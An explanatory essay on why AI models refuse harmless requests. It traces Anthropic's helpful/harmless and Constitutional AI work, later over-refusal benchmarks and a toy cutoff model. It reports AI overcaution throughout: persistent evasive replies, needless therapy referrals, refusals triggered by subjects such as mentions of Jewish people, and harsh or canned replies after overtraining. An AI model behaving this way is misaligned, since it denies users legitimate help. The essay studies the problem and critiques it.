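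Mixing datasets does not by itself explain the conflict. Large reward models trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data combined with OpenAI's summarization comparisons did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

Bai and colleagues suggested that the combined reward models might first identify the kind of conversation, then score the reply on that basis. Another of their experiments shows how easy that first step could be. They measured how far a prompt's internal representation in a language model was from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Without using any red-teaming examples, this measure scored a random red-teaming prompt as more distant than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten examples, a separate classifier reached 94%, and even a 13-million-parameter model reached 86%.

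However, the two kinds of conversation differ in subject as well as in harmfulness. The auditors found that the helpfulness conversations were often about cooking, history or holidays, while the red-teaming ones were often about digital piracy, relationships or alcohol. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming prompts. Some of those prompts were harmless, such as a question about what the assistant would write in alphabet soup.

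A reward model could therefore learn to favor refusals whenever the subject resembled red teaming. It would still do well on held-out comparisons from the same two sources, but it might reward a policy for sending someone to therapy after a bad day at work. Anthropic's suggestion that workers ask for help with an angry email addressed this problem, because the request seemed harmful but wasn't.

### What the combined policy gave up

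When crowdworkers compared the final online policies on helpfulness alone, they preferred the policy trained only for helpfulness to the one trained for both goals. But the helpfulness-only policy was far easier to red-team. The combined policy was much less harmful and still very helpful, although it is hard to read from the published graphs exactly how much helpfulness it lost.

In comparisons with the professional writers, the combined policy did slightly better than the helpfulness-only one, but many of those prompts were easy, so this is weak evidence that harmlessness training didn't reduce helpfulness.

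The combined policy may have lost on helpfulness because it was too cautious, or because it spent part of its training on red-teaming prompts. The ratings do not distinguish between these explanations. Bai and colleagues thought their data collection was partly responsible and found that the conflict between the goals shrank in larger reward models. Even so, they believed the conflict was real and expected caution to reduce performance somewhat.

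### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which described a method meant to remove evasive replies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported that once the earlier assistant received an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

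The two papers describe the old task slightly differently. In April, the researchers wrote that they had asked workers to choose the more harmful reply. In December, they wrote that they had simply asked for the more harmless one, though a footnote in that paper names asking for the more harmful reply as another possible cause. In both accounts, the workers had no instruction to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one.

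The new method used no human labels for harmlessness. The researchers began with an RLHF policy trained only to be helpful and gave it red-teaming prompts. One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the policy recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then prompted it to criticize its reply and rewrite it. The revised reply called hacking an invasion of privacy and strongly advised against it.

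"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" collected four rounds of criticism and revision for each prompt, each round using one of 16 written principles. It then trained a language model to imitate the revised replies, along with helpful replies to ordinary requests. Reinforcement learning started from this model, which already tended to engage with sensitive subjects.

Next, the new policy wrote pairs of replies to red-teaming prompts, and a separate language model judged which reply better followed a randomly chosen principle. The researchers fitted a reward model to 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used it to train the policy with reinforcement learning. This training started from the same model that had written the compared replies, which the researchers suspected would improve results early in training. They proposed repeating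 the process with new AI judgments as the policy changed, but left that for future work.

In crowdworkers' comparisons, the new policies were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than policies trained on human labels for both goals. The researchers described them as "virtually never evasive". Some trade-off remained, since a version in which the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing seemed slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful.

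However, these ratings favor the new method because the researchers had changed the instructions to make crowdworkers prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The older method's reward model had trained on human comparisons collected without this instruction, so crowdworkers judged its policy by a standard that its training labels did not reflect. The researchers had also switched to workers from a different company.

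The older method's results show how much the instruction mattered. Late in training, the policy's harmlessness rating among crowdworkers fell, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive. But the policy became steadily less harmful by an automatic measure based on workers' earlier ratings of how far they had succeeded in getting harmful replies. Its replies could be getting safer and still lose more comparisons, because the workers now penalized evasiveness.

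*Constitutional AI* does not establish that AI judges caused the improvement, because the researchers changed the source of the labels, the standard for a good reply and the policy's starting point at the same time. Human workers choosing the best reply under the new standard might have produced a similar policy. The December paper does not include that experiment, which would have tested the fix proposed in April.

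When the researchers trained the new policies for too long, the policies became overly harsh towards users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-teaming prompts. The reassurances resembled the earlier habit of recommending therapy. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreactions seemed to help, but Bai and colleagues claimed only to have partially resolved the original problem.

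### Excessive refusal in later models

Models still refuse harmless requests, but the rate varies enormously. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, some of them several years old. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful replies to toxic ones. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests for excessive refusal:

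| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful replies to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was almost zero (−0.032). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.4, so a moderate trade-off remains possible. The harmful-reply rates are less certain than the refusal rates because the two AI judges often disagreed about which replies were harmful.

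Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same family tended to behave alike across generations, which they took as a sign that post-training matters more than size or architecture. They also found refusals that seemed to depend on the subject alone. On another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who said only that they were proud to be Jewish.

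*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for why models refuse harmless requests. Harmful requests in safety training data also contain harmless wording, and a model can learn to refuse when it meets that wording elsewhere. The paper reports that taking these cues into account during safety training gave a better balance between answering harmless requests and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The uneven mix of subjects in Anthropic's data could have created similar cues. The audit in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* trained three small models on that data and found that it could lead to exaggerated refusals that differed between demographic groups.

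Studies that apply different safety methods to the same models do find a trade-off. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several methods on models that write out their reasoning before answering. One method, R2D, made the models refuse many more harmful requests, but often many more harmless ones too. Another, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. The paper's own method still made the models refuse some harmless requests.

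### Is the conflict in the goals or in the labels?

A simple invented model shows how both sets of findings can be true. Suppose an assistant gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a cutoff. The scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless requests and on a higher value for harmful ones.

| Average score of harmful requests | Cutoff | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
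|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

For either assistant, raising the cutoff reduces refusals of harmless requests but increases answers to harmful ones. An assistant that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can still reduce both errors at once. If models differ in both this ability and their cutoffs, the two error rates need not be correlated across models. The same reasoning helps explain why Anthropic's larger reward models handled mixed data better.

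On this evidence, most of the early exaggeration probably came from the labels and the balance of training, not from an unavoidable conflict between the goals. The reward models could learn both goals from mixed data. The red-teaming labels barely rewarded good explanations, and stock refusals became much rarer once Anthropic trained towards a standard that did. More frequent rounds were not enough because the researchers had to change what they asked labelers to judge.

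But better labels cannot remove the conflict completely, because an assistant cannot always tell why someone is asking. A worried parent and someone planning a poisoning might both ask how many of a certain pill would be dangerous. A good reply can point to a poison control line and ask what has happened, which helps the parent more than a flat refusal would, but the assistant must still decide whether to give the number.
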